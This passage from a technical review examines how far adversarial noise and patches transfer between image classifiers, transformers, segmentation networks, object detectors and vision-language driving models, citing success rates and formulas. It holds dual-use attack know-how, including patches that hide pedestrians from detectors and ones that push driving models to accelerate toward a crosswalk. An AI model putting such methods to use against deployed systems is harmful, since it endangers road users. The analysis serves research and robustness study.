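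*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) compared the two objectives using noise that was made on ResNet-50 and covered the whole picture. On DenseNet-121, the noise produced the target class 40.5% of the time with cross-entropy and 77.9% with the raw score. On VGG16, the rates were 9.6% and 40.0%.

This fits the model above, because a surplus on the source network leaves more evidence for the chosen class after the effect shrinks. If the toaster patch raised its class by 16 points instead of 8, "toaster" would come first on the test network once $\rho$ exceeded 0.33. The first error would then be the chosen class, because "toaster" would overtake "husky" directly.

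### Features that several networks share

Some evidence for a class does carry over between networks. Springer and colleagues looked for it by changing the source network instead of the attack, using adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. Training limited the total length of the noise across all pixels, and a limit of 0.1 makes a network only slightly robust. The table gives target success on three test networks with the raw-score objective.

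| Source network | DenseNet-121 | VGG16 | ResNet-50 V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 77.9% | 40.0% | 15.3% |
| Slightly robust (limit 0.1) | 84.0% | 78.8% | 64.5% |
| More robust (limit 1) | 67.0% | 62.4% | 59.5% |

Springer and colleagues' explanation is that a slightly robust network no longer responds to many of the fragile patterns peculiar to one network, so the attack has to use features that other networks share. With more training, the source network also stops responding to features that ordinary networks still use, and transfer drops again.

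The gain was small on DenseNet-121, where transfer was already good, and large on the other two. Noise from the ordinary ResNet-50 transferred less well to ResNet-50 V2, a revised version of the same design, than to VGG16. Networks with similar architectures evidently don't always use the same features.

It isn't clear how little robustness is enough. Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Everywhere Attack*, used a ResNet-50 trained with a limit of only 0.01. Compared with an ordinary ResNet-50, this model improved transfer to DenseNet-121 for all six attacks but reduced transfer to VGG16 for five of them.

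Naseer and colleagues' generator aims at shared features in another way. Its objective doesn't mention the target's score at all. The generator learns to produce noisy pictures for which the source network's outputs resemble its outputs for real photographs of the target class. If $P'$ stands for the outputs on noisy pictures and $Q$ for those on real photographs of the class, the main part of the loss is

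$$\mathcal{L} = D_{KL}(P' \,\|\, Q) + D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, P')$$

where $D_{KL}$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Noise from a generator trained against ResNet-50 produced the chosen class on DenseNet-121 for 81.6% of pictures, averaged over ten classes. An older generator that used the cross-entropy loss reached 71.7%. Naseer and colleagues also trained their generator on paintings instead of photographs, and it did no worse, at 84.8%. That suggests, as Zhang and colleagues found for universal noise, that the pictures underneath matter little.

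How well a class transfers still depends on the class. For six of the target classes, Naseer and colleagues give the individual success rates from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121:

| Target class | Target success on DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|
| rapeseed | 49.6% |
| sewing machine | 67.3% |
| anemone fish | 74.5% |
| buckle | 77.1% |
| sea urchin | 89.1% |
| lipstick | 95.2% |

"Lipstick" is the easiest of these, but it was the hardest of the five classes for the small patches in *Tutorial 10*. A class that is easy to target with whole-picture noise may not be easy to target with a patch, so these rates are a poor guide to which patches will transfer.

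Two networks can also rely on different features to recognise the same class. Naseer and colleagues trained one generator against DenseNet-121 and another against DenseNet-169, both for the class "snowmobile". The patterns from DenseNet-121 emphasised the snowmobile's blades, while those from DenseNet-169 emphasised pine trees, which often appear in the background of snowmobile photographs. A pattern of pine trees would be of limited use against a network that relies on blades. Training against several DenseNet models raised average target success on ResNet-50 from 68.7% to 88.8%, presumably because the generator then had to produce more than one kind of feature.

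### Noise made with CLIP

*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* relies most heavily on shared features. Its attack adds a single noise pattern to the whole picture instead of using a patch. The attacker needs a list of the attacked network's classes and a public collection of other pictures, but not the network's weights or any queries to it. The source network is CLIP, which was trained on pictures and their captions to score how well any text describes a picture. The attacker optimises the noise to move CLIP's internal description of a picture towards the name of the target class and away from the names of the other classes.

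With "hen" as the target class, this pattern succeeded on an average of 77.2% of ImageNet pictures for residual networks and 80.1% for dense ones. The source network, CLIP, had not been trained to sort pictures into ImageNet's classes. The earlier suggestion that the source and test networks may need the same training data for a class to transfer therefore doesn't hold for whole-picture noise.

The paper's attack had the highest average success rate of the seven it compares, at 69.7% over seven families of network. However, three methods that used an ordinary ResNet-50 as the source did better on dense networks, with 81.0%, 88.4% and 94.5%. CLIP's advantage came mainly from other designs. The high rates may not be typical, because all the ImageNet results in this comparison are for one class and the default limit on the noise was 32 steps, twice that of most studies discussed here.

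Shared features aren't enough by themselves, as the paper's ablation shows. During optimisation, the attack randomly rotates, shifts, resizes and partly covers the pictures. Without these alterations, success on residual networks fell from 77.6% to 2.4%. It seems that CLIP has many patterns of its own that raise the score for "hen", and that the optimisation settles on shared ones only when the alterations make the others unreliable. Leaving out the names of the other classes also reduced success sharply, to 20.4%.

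### Residual, dense and VGG networks as sources

Transfer has been tested in both directions for whole-picture noise, but not for patches. The table gives target success rates for Zeng and colleagues' baseline, which optimises the raw score separately for each picture, and for Naseer and colleagues' generator. The VGG network is VGG16 for the baseline and VGG19 for the generator.

| Source network | Test network | Raw score, per picture | Generator |
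|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 70.0% | 81.6% |
| ResNet-50 | VGG | 61.9% | 78.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | 42.6% | 68.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | VGG | 36.3% | 58.9% |
| VGG | ResNet-50 | 10.6% | 45.9% |
| VGG | DenseNet-121 | 12.8% | 45.8% |

Naseer and colleagues think noise transfers better between residual and dense networks because both have skip connections, which are shortcuts between layers. The table gives this some support, since noise from either network did somewhat better on the other than on VGG. But the choice of source network mattered much more. Noise from ResNet-50 transferred well even to VGG, while noise from VGG transferred poorly to both of the others.

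The few results for patches fit this pattern. Croce and colleagues' patches transferred slightly from ResNet to VGG but not in the other direction, and Yang and colleagues' patches came from VGG19, so some of those failures may be due to using VGG as the source. The choice of source can't be the whole explanation, because even from ResNet to VGG the patches succeeded on only 3.3% of pictures, compared with 62% and 78% for noise from ResNet-50. No results were available for patches from a dense network to a residual one, but the table suggests they would transfer worse than patches in the opposite direction.

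Naseer and colleagues found that transfer within a family of networks also got worse as the difference in size grew, whether the target was larger or smaller than the source. Noise from ResNet-152 transferred better to ResNet-50 than to ResNet-18, even though ResNet-18 is the weaker network.

Skip connections also offer a way to improve the attack. According to Naseer and colleagues, Wu and colleagues found in 2020 that noise transfers better when the attacker gives more weight to gradients that come through the shortcuts. The gradient through a residual block, which outputs $u + F(u)$, has two parts, and the attacker can shrink one of them by a factor $\gamma$ below one:

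$$I + \frac{\partial F}{\partial u} \quad\longrightarrow\quad I + \gamma\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial u}$$

The identity matrix $I$ comes from the shortcut. The terms for each block multiply, so a route through the layers of ten blocks has $\gamma^{10}$ of its usual weight, or about a thousandth when $\gamma$ is 0.5, and short routes dominate. One plausible reason this helps is that long routes depend on more of the network's particular weights.

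The benefit is well measured for untargeted noise. In Wang and colleagues' test, the method raised the error rate on VGG-16 from 57.9% to 73.2%. For targeted noise, Naseer and colleagues report 25.9% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, compared with 3.2% for an attack using momentum alone and 16.2% for one that also resizes the picture at random. They don't say which of these two attacks they combined the method with, so it may have added anywhere from 10 to 23 points. The 25.9% is far below the 84.4% that their generator reached in the same test.

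Success rates from different papers are hard to compare, even for nominally the same attack. For the raw-score attack from ResNet-50 to VGG16, Zeng and colleagues report 61.9%, Springer and colleagues 40.0% and Wang and colleagues 22.8%. Zeng and colleagues' VGG16 uses batch normalisation, a standard rescaling of the values inside a network. Naseer and colleagues report that this makes networks easier to fool with targeted noise. Two networks called "ResNet-50" can also behave quite differently under attack. Wang and colleagues recommend newer ResNet weights from a popular software library because those networks are more robust, and their raw-score attack succeeded on only 57.2% of pictures even on the source network itself.

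### Networks that look in different places

Zeng and colleagues propose that transfer also fails because networks respond to different parts of a picture. They used heatmaps to find which parts of a noisy picture contributed most to the target class. With noise made on VGG16, the parts that contributed most in VGG16 covered only 38% of those that contributed most in ResNet-50. If the evidence for the target class, say a marmoset, is in the top left corner and the test network responds mainly to the bottom right, the attack will probably fail.

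The "everywhere" attack is designed to spread evidence for the target class across the whole picture. It divides the picture into 16 blocks. At each update, it optimises the noise on the whole picture and on nine randomly chosen blocks, each shown alone on a blank background. With this attack, the coverage for ResNet-50 rose from 38% to 65%.

This method also adds noise to the whole picture, with full access to a source network and no queries to the test network. Zeng and colleagues tested six existing attacks with and without it, and it helped most where transfer was poor. From VGG16 to ResNet-50, it raised a cross-entropy attack from 0.3% to 16.4%. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, it added about 4 points to the best existing attack, which already reached 83.3%. That combination also beat Naseer and colleagues' generator on DenseNet-121 over the same ten classes, by 93.7% to 79.5%.

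The heatmaps are not proof that better coverage caused the improvement. Each update now uses ten pictures instead of one, and cutting out blocks alters the pictures severely, which might help by discouraging patterns that only work on the source network. A fairer control would give the original attacks ten ordinary random alterations per update.

Wang and colleagues describe this attack as the best of the targeted methods in its category. But L2T, designed for untargeted attacks, did better in the same table, with 80.5% against 64.2% on VGG-16 and 79.4% against 44.5% on Inception-v3.

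### Do these findings hold for patches?

The one direct test is discouraging, because adding momentum, which helps noise transfer, didn't help Croce and colleagues' patches.

Momentum's failure to help targeted patches may have more to do with the targeted goal than with patches. Momentum became known for improving untargeted attacks. In Wang and colleagues' test, it raised the error rate on VGG-16 from 36.5% to 57.9%. For targeted noise from ResNet-50, Naseer and colleagues found that it raised success only from 1.4% to 3.4% on DenseNet-121 and from 0.9% to 1.6% on VGG19.

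A patch has to produce its evidence for the target class from a small area, whereas noise can cover the whole picture. If a network averages its final features over a 7 by 7 grid, whole-picture noise can add a little evidence in each of the 49 cells. A patch 50 pixels wide covers the area of about 2.4 cells, so it has to add about 20 times as much evidence per cell to reach the same total, ignoring any spillover into neighbouring cells.

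Yu and colleagues showed that patches do this on their source network by producing extremely long feature vectors. Another network may well recognise the same colours and shapes but respond with vectors of ordinary length. The patch would then work no better than a small photograph of the object, which the toaster control showed to be almost useless. If this is right, a transferable patch needs features that other networks both share and respond to unusually strongly. None of the studies discussed here has measured feature vectors on a test network, so this remains a guess.

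Reaching more cells isn't enough by itself, since Croce and colleagues' frames, which run all the way around the picture, didn't transfer either.

Class features that networks share can work in patches under some conditions. Yang and colleagues' class textures came from VGG19 but also forced the chosen class on residual and dense networks, which shows that the networks have texture features in common. The attack needed thousands of queries per picture, so it does not show that an attacker could exploit these features without queries.

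Like the "everywhere" attack, the repeated pineapple patches in *Tutorial 10* happen to put evidence for the target class in several places. A universal patch needs this repetition less than noise does, because the attacker has already optimised it to work at any position.

Brown and colleagues, Pintor and colleagues and the tutorial all used cross-entropy, and none tried the raw score. The raw score could help patches less than it helps noise, because a universal patch always fails on some pictures, and on those the cross-entropy gradient doesn't fade. The studies also don't report patches made on slightly robust source networks or with extra weight on skip connections.

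Pintor and colleagues combined random positions, rotations and three source networks, but their patches still rarely produced the target class on new networks. Random alterations and multiple sources help noise a great deal, but so far they have not given small universal patches reliable control over the class.

### Patches from a generator, with ResNet-50 as a guide

Kazoom and colleagues reported the highest success rates for targeted patches on a dense network, above 99% on DenseNet-121 with their generator's patches at both 32 and 64 pixels. They also tested five other networks, four of them transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of small tiles. Target success on the transformers ranged from 29% to 99% with 32-pixel patches and was above 99% on all four with 64-pixel patches.

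Each patch in these results is fitted to the network it is tested on, because the loss used to train the generator includes that network's own probability for the target class. The strong results therefore don't show transfer, although the paper describes the attack as black-box and ResNet-50 as a surrogate. ResNet-50 only decides where to put the patch.

Training also updates the generator by gradient descent on that loss, which normally requires gradients from the attacked network. Kazoom and colleagues say they don't need these gradients, but they don't describe a way to estimate them. They also don't report the number of queries, only a running time of up to 24 hours on one graphics processor. An attacker with neither the network's weights nor unlimited queries couldn't use the method as described.

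The choice of position may transfer, since positions chosen from ResNet-50's heatmap also worked well for attacks on DenseNet-121. This is uncertain, though, because the patches were trained at those positions.

The paper compares its 64-pixel patches with seven earlier methods. It reports a target success rate of 11.3% for Brown and colleagues' method, although the tutorial's patches of the same size and kind reached at least 86% on the network they were made on, even after allowing for repeated copies. The paper doesn't report which networks the earlier patches were made on or tested on. If they were made on other networks, they had to transfer to the attacked network, while the paper's own patches were fitted to it.

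The published figures are also inconsistent. The impossible pair of rates mentioned earlier probably combines results from two different transformers. Target success is also 57.91% in one table and 97.91% in another for what appears to be the same transformer, with 64-pixel patches at random positions.

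## Do the same patterns hold for transformers and for tasks other than classification?

A patch can be optimised to fool a transformer at least as easily as a similar convolutional network, but there is little evidence on whether a patch made for one also fools the other. In tasks other than classification, transfer ranges from almost none between networks that label street scenes to very strong between some pedestrian detectors. Nearly all of this work counts any error as a success or uses a task with few possible outputs, so it adds little to the evidence on making a network output one chosen class out of 1,000.

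### Why a small patch can affect a transformer differently

A vision transformer cuts a picture into square tiles, typically 196 tiles of 16 by 16 pixels, and represents each tile by a vector. Every layer mixes these vectors in a step called attention, which Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, write as

$$u_i^{\ell} = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, u_j^{\ell-1}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(Z_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(Z_{ik})}$$

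Here $u_i^{\ell}$ is the vector of tile $i$ in layer $\ell$. The score $Z_{ij}$, computed from the vectors of tiles $i$ and $j$, determines how much tile $j$ contributes. In a convolutional network, a patch first affects only nearby cells, and its influence spreads gradually from layer to layer. In a transformer, a patch that gives one tile very high scores can dominate every other tile's vector within a single layer.

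Gu and colleagues tested whether this makes transformers easier to fool. They trained two DeiT transformers and two residual networks of similar size with the same settings, then replaced whole tiles with optimised pixels. The attacks were untargeted and white-box, and each patch had to work on only one picture. The table gives error rates on pictures that both networks in a pair had classified correctly.

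| Network | 1 tile (0.5% of the picture) | 2 tiles | 4 tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 30.6% | 59.3% | 87.2% |
| DeiT-small | 61.5% | 95.4% | 100% |
| ResNet-18 | 39.4% | 73.8% | 96.1% |
| DeiT-tiny | 63.3% | 95.8% | 100% |

The order reversed when the tiles had ordinary image corruptions instead. With 96 of the 196 tiles corrupted, ResNet-50 made errors on 18.2% of pictures and DeiT-small on 7.4%. Transformers seem good at ignoring irrelevant content but easy to fool with content optimised to attract attention. This may explain why DevoPatch, which pastes in parts of unoptimised photographs, needed a larger area on the transformer ViT-B than on ResNet-152.

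Attention is probably the cause. MLP-Mixer, which also uses tiles but has no attention, had an error rate of 31.4% with one tile, close to ResNet-50's. Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, was about as hard to fool as the convolutional networks. A result for one transformer may therefore not hold for another.

It was also harder to make transformers predict a chosen class than to cause any error. With one tile and a random target class, Gu and colleagues report fooling rates of 24.9% for DeiT-small and 7.4% for ResNet-50. They define the fooling rate as the share of pictures misclassified, so these figures may include pictures misclassified as something other than the target, and the real gap in difficulty between the two goals could be even wider.

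*Patch-Fool* (2022) also found that transformers aren't necessarily more robust than convolutional networks when an attack concentrates on a single tile. But *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026), which optimised patches separately on three object detectors, found the transformer harder to fool. Its patches hid objects from the transformer, YOLOS, in 59.1% of cases, compared with 77.5% for YOLOv5 and 89.7% for Faster R-CNN, which are both convolutional.

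These success rates and Kazoom and colleagues' high rates on transformers all come from patches fitted to the attacked network. Gu and colleagues tried their patches on other networks, where they hardly worked. But the patches hardly worked on other pictures either, so they were unlikely to transfer to other networks anyway.

### A test with only two classes

Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, report that patches transfer from convolutional networks to vision transformers, with success rates from 40% to almost 100%. However, they probably optimised the patches on the transformers themselves, so their results most likely show that the attack method also works on transformers, not that finished patches transfer. Their introduction describes making patches on YOLOv5 and moving them to transformers, but their method section describes adapting an attack on convolutional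 detectors and running it for a different number of steps on each transformer.

The four transformers classified pictures as person or non-person, and the patch had to make them miss the person. For a picture of a person, the only wrong class is non-person, so the targeted and untargeted goals are identical.

| Pre-training of the transformer | Success rate |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, with labels | 40.04% |
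| ImageNet with 1,000 classes, with labels | 66.40% |
| DINOv3, a newer version of DINO | 65.17% |
| DINO, on ImageNet without labels | 99.97% |

All four networks have the same basic architecture, so something else must explain the differences. Cools and colleagues suggest that pre-training on more varied data makes a network more robust. That is plausible, but they made only one patch for each network, and the number of optimisation steps ranged from 3,024 to 5,328.

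The patches also covered 30% to 60% of the picture at random positions, so they could often hide much of the person. Without a control using random patches, we can't tell how many errors occurred simply because part of the picture was covered. DINOv3 may have made some of its errors even without a patch. It recognised only 68.6% of people in clean pictures according to one table, although another lists its clean accuracy as 94.2%.

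### Segmentation networks that barely affect one another

A segmentation network assigns a class such as "road" or "building" to every pixel. In *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025) made untargeted patches for six convolutional networks and a transformer, SegFormer. They pasted each patch into the centre of street pictures from the Cityscapes dataset, covering 1.9% of each one.

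They measured the damage by mean intersection over union. For each class, this is the number of pixels given that class in both the network's output and the correct labelling, divided by the number given it in either. The average over all classes is 1 for a perfect result. The table compares a patch of random noise, the patch made on the network itself, and the most harmful of the six patches made on other networks.

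| Test network | Random patch | Its own patch | Worst patch from another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-L | 0.8996 | 0.7914 | 0.8982 |
| PIDNet-M | 0.8619 | 0.7316 | 0.8613 |
| PIDNet-S | 0.8652 | 0.7791 | 0.8629 |
| ICNet | 0.6555 | 0.6204 | 0.6538 |
| BiSeNetV1 | 0.7110 | 0.6505 | 0.7115 |
| BiSeNetV2 | 0.6844 | 0.2991 | 0.6844 |
| SegFormer | 0.8118 | 0.4491 | 0.8097 |

Patches did not transfer between convolutional networks and SegFormer in either direction, or from one convolutional network to another. No patch lowered another network's score by more than 0.0023 compared with random noise.

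Differences in architecture can't fully explain this, because the three PIDNets belong to one family and differ mainly in size. Differences in training data can't either, since all seven networks were trained on Cityscapes. The attack was also untargeted, so any wrong label counted as success, which is an easier goal than forcing a particular label.

A more likely reason is how Shekhar and colleagues made the patches. They optimised each patch on one source network and always pasted the patch in the centre of the picture. They resized, cropped and flipped the street pictures before pasting, but never transformed the patch itself. This may produce patterns specific to the source network, so using several networks and randomly changing the patch's size and colour might improve transfer.

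In the examples that Shekhar and colleagues show, convolutional networks mislabelled mainly the area around the patch, while SegFormer also mislabelled distant parts of the scene, as one would expect from attention. However, the examples don't include BiSeNetV2, the convolutional network whose score fell the most, so damage to convolutional networks may not always be local.

### Hiding people and vehicles from detectors

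A detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box a class and a confidence score. To hide a person, a patch has to lower the score of every box around them below a threshold. This resembles an untargeted attack because the patch doesn't have to make the detector predict any particular class.

Three studies from 2026 found substantial transfer between detectors. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, because they tested joint patches from different combinations of detectors and included plain patches as controls. They placed a patch at the centre of each object and measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or draws wrong boxes.

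| Test detector | Plain grey, white or noise patch | Joint patches made with this detector | Joint patch made on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 53.8 to 60.1 | 22.9 to 33.1 | 28.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 45.6 to 52.5 | 28.3 to 29.4 | 33.9 |
| SSD | 52.1 to 56.9 | 21.0 to 30.7 | 32.1 |

A patch optimised jointly on two detectors lowered the third detector's score by 12 to 26 points more than the most harmful plain patch did. Much of the damage therefore came from the optimised pattern, not just from covering the object. Leaving YOLOv5 out of the optimisation made surprisingly little difference to how much the patch harmed it. The patch optimised on the other two detectors harmed YOLOv5 more than the patch optimised on YOLOv5 and SSD did.

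Joint optimisation may have helped, but the gain over a single source looks modest. Two older kinds of patch made only on YOLOv5 lowered SSD's score to 37.5 and 40.1, while the joint patch lowered it to 32.1. Zhu and colleagues also used a different method to make the joint patch, so the number of source networks may not explain the whole improvement.

Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, used a much larger pattern, a clothing texture that covers about 85% of a person's body. A texture optimised on YOLO-v5 hid people from YOLO-v2 in 87% of cases. Plain white, grey and random textures did so in only 13% to 17% of cases, so covering the body alone was not enough.

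Transfer to other kinds of detector was weaker. In the cross-detector comparison, textures made on YOLO detectors hid people from Faster R-CNN in 4% to 30% of cases. Another table conflicts with this range, listing 79% for a texture made on YOLO-v2. The lower figures seem more typical, since seven older patches made on YOLO-v2 reached 20% to 30% on Faster R-CNN in the same table, compared with about 6% for the plain controls.

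All the detectors learned from the same dataset, MS COCO, so differences in training data are unlikely to explain the weaker transfer. Architecture probably matters, but so does which detector the texture was made on. Textures made on Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector, hid people from YOLO detectors in about 74% of cases, while textures made on YOLO detectors hid people from Deformable DETR in 16% to 62%. Deformable DETR processes the picture with ResNet-50, a convolutional network, before its transformer layers. Whole-picture noise made on ResNet-50 also transferred unusually well, so the convolutional part may partly explain why Deformable DETR's textures transfer well.

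The texture didn't always transfer between models in the same family either. When it came from YOLO-v2, YOLO-v8 still found 64% of people, YOLO-v10 found 67%, and YOLO-v12 found 92%. YOLO-v12 uses attention, but Huang and colleagues didn't test whether that was why it found more people.

Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, report stronger transfer to Faster R-CNN. They made patches on each of eight convolutional detectors and tested them on all eight, counting each detector's output on clean pictures as a score of 100. On the INRIA pedestrian dataset, Faster R-CNN's score fell to 28 with its own patch and to between 32 and 44 with patches made on YOLO detectors.

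These figures depend on how one reads the table's columns. The heading labels them as the detector used to make the patch, while the text describes them as the detector under attack. The text is probably right, because on that reading the patch made on a detector is the most harmful to that detector in five of eight cases on INRIA, compared with one of eight on the other reading. Yan and colleagues didn't include a random patch, so some of the damage may come from the patch covering people.

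Patches optimised for classification had much less effect on detectors. When Kumar and Agarwal tested Pintor and colleagues' ImageNet patches on Faster R-CNN and four YOLO detectors, mean average precision fell by only 3 to 4 points, for instance from 36.9 to 33.6 on Faster R-CNN. Some or all of that drop could be due to the patches covering objects. The task a patch is optimised for therefore seems to matter a great deal, even when the networks have similar convolutional layers.

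### Traffic signs and one network that resisted

*The Outline of Deception* used untargeted patches, each made for a single picture. Gtsrb-CNN resisted the patches made on the other three networks. All four networks were trained on the same dataset and tested on the same 53 kinds of sign, so neither the training data nor the number of classes can explain the difference.

Patches made on Gtsrb-CNN succeeded against it on up to 84% of pictures, compared with 80% for ResNet-50 and 92% for MobileNet, so it wasn't unusually hard to fool directly. It was mainly resistant to patches made on the other networks, which suggests that it relies on different features. Its architecture could explain this, but with only one such network, the cause could also be its particular weights.

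Patches made on Gtsrb-CNN still had some effect on the other networks after printing. In photographs taken from several distances and angles, they succeeded 78.3% of the time on Gtsrb-CNN, 51.7% on ResNet-50, 46.7% on ResNet-18 and 43.3% on MobileNet. All four networks had recognised the clean printed signs correctly, so poor photographs alone don't explain the errors. However, the researchers printed the patches that had transferred best in the digital test, so an attacker should expect lower rates from an arbitrary patch.

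### Driving models and the normalised transfer rate

Vision-language driving models take camera images and describe in words what the vehicle should do. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) compared three of these models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in a driving simulator. They made a patch for each model using about 6,000 queries and no access to its weights, then displayed the patch on a roadside advertisement.

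To compare transfer between models, they divide a patch's success rate on the test model by its success rate on the source model:

$$T_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ii}}$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the success rate on model $j$ of a patch made on model $i$. A normalised transfer rate of 1 means the patch succeeds as often on the test model as on its source model, and 0.5 means it succeeds half as often.

In one scenario, the vehicle approaches a pedestrian on a crosswalk, and the patch has to make the model recommend accelerating. The table gives success rates in percent, with the normalised transfer rate in brackets.

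| Patch made on | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0 | 58.3 (0.77) | 62.1 (0.82) |
| OmniDrive | 61.7 (0.73) | 84.4 | 68.5 (0.81) |
| LeapVAD | 65.2 (0.91) | 72.1 (1.01) | 71.7 |

The published rate from LeapVAD to OmniDrive is 0.85, which doesn't follow from the formula. It seems to come from dividing by OmniDrive's success rate with its own patch, 84.4%, instead of LeapVAD's. In a second scenario, on a highway, the patch had to make the model turn towards a barrier. The success rates were similar, and the results contain the same error.

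The correction weakens Fernandez and colleagues' conclusion that patches transfer well between Dolphins and LeapVAD because the two models have similar vision encoders, the parts that process the picture. LeapVAD's patch worked better on OmniDrive, which they describe as having a different encoder, than on Dolphins. The other two patches' success rates differed by just 4 to 7 percentage points between their two test models, and each rate comes from only five simulated drives. Similar encoders may help patches transfer, but these results are weak evidence for it.

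The attack is targeted, yet its rates are far above those for targeted patches on ImageNet. On the same scale, the normalised transfer rate is 0.03 for Croce and colleagues' patches from ResNet to VGG and 0.66 for the pineapple patch in *Tutorial 10*, though repeated copies probably inflate the second figure. A driving model has only a few actions to recommend, so a patch can make it recommend the target action far more easily than it can make an ImageNet classifier predict one class out of 1,000.

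The models may also recommend the unsafe action fairly often without any patch. Fernandez and colleagues measured how often this happened but didn't report the results. If $b_i$ and $b_j$ are the rates of the unsafe action without a patch on the source and test models, a fairer measure would be

$$T'_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij} - b_j}{A_{ii} - b_i}$$

For example, if both models recommended accelerating in 40% of frames without a patch, the rate from Dolphins to OmniDrive would fall from 0.77 to 0.51. This correction hardly matters for targeted patches on ImageNet, because the baseline is about 0.1%.
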